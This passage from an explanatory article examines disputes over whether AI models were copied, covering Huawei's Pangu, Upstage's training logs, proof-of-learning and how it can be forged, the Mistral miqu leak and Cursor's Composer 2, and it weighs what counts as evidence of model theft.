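An earlier dispute, in July 2025, also began with weights, when an anonymous analysis found a correlation of 0.927 between the attention parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the analysis also cited a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), Huawei said it had developed and trained the model independently. The Decoder noted that the analysis later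 disappeared from GitHub.

Neither piece of evidence settles whether Huawei reused the weights. The value of 0.927 means little unless we know how often independent models score as high, and the copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some code, which it could have done without reusing the weights.

### Training records

Upstage answered the accusation within a day by showing how it had trained the model. Digital Today reported that the company disclosed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) at a briefing, which was streamed online and attended by about 70 people from industry and government. Ko apologised the next day and admitted that he had gone public before checking his analysis further.

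A training record is good evidence because a genuine one takes a lot of computation to produce. In proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, the developer saves successive checkpoints and the data used between them, and a judge can rerun some of the steps to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. But Szyller and colleagues point to later work showing that a thief can forge such a proof. The thief makes up a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen model, then uses the methods used to create adversarial examples to alter training data until each step appears to produce the next checkpoint.

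If a developer makes a timestamped commitment to each checkpoint during training, a forger can't invent the series of checkpoints after a dispute begins. A forger could still prepare the series earlier and release the commitments gradually, but they would all date from after the theft. An owner who had committed to the original model before releasing it could show which came first. But an earlier date doesn't show that the later model derives from the earlier one, and Asokan lists robustness against false accusations among the things that still need improvement.

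Training records are also better evidence of whether weights were copied than of whether a model was distilled. A thief who trained a new model on answers from the owner's model would have a genuine record of that training. The judge would have to examine where the training text came from, and the thief could lie about that.

A decision soon afterwards in the South Korean programme did depend on weights. On 15 January, the ministry eliminated another competitor, Naver Cloud, and Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reported that the reason was the weights of an encoder, a component that converts inputs into a form the rest of the model can use. The ministry was applying the programme's rules on self-reliance, so its decision was not a finding of theft.

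### When a match is not theft

Some disputes over a model's origin end when someone who knows the answer discloses it. In early 2024, an anonymous user published a language model called miqu-1-70b, and many people suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quoted the CEO, Arthur Mensch, as saying that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral identify it, but Mensch's statement ended the speculation.

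Mistral had trained that model from Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, so a fingerprint of Llama 2 might also have matched miqu. The match would have correctly shown that miqu descended from Llama 2, but not who had leaked it or whose model it was.

A match can also be correct when no one has done anything wrong. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying what it was built on. cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* describes how a developer found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a response from Cursor's service. The name pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Moonshot researcher then found that both models split text into tokens exactly the same way.

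Cursor confirmed the connection, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported Cursor's estimate that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Even if an ownership test had correctly linked Composer 2 to Kimi, an accusation of theft based on it would have been wrong. The model's name was easier to find than any fingerprint, but a thief could easily have changed it.

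The disputes over Llama3-V, miqu, Solar and Composer 2 all ended with an apology or a confirmation from someone involved, so no judge had to decide how much weight to give a match as evidence. In court, the owner would also have to show that the copying was unlawful. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if no one can hold copyright in a model's outputs. An owner might instead argue that the suspect model's developer broke the terms of service, but would need account records to show who sent the queries, because a match between two models doesn't show that.
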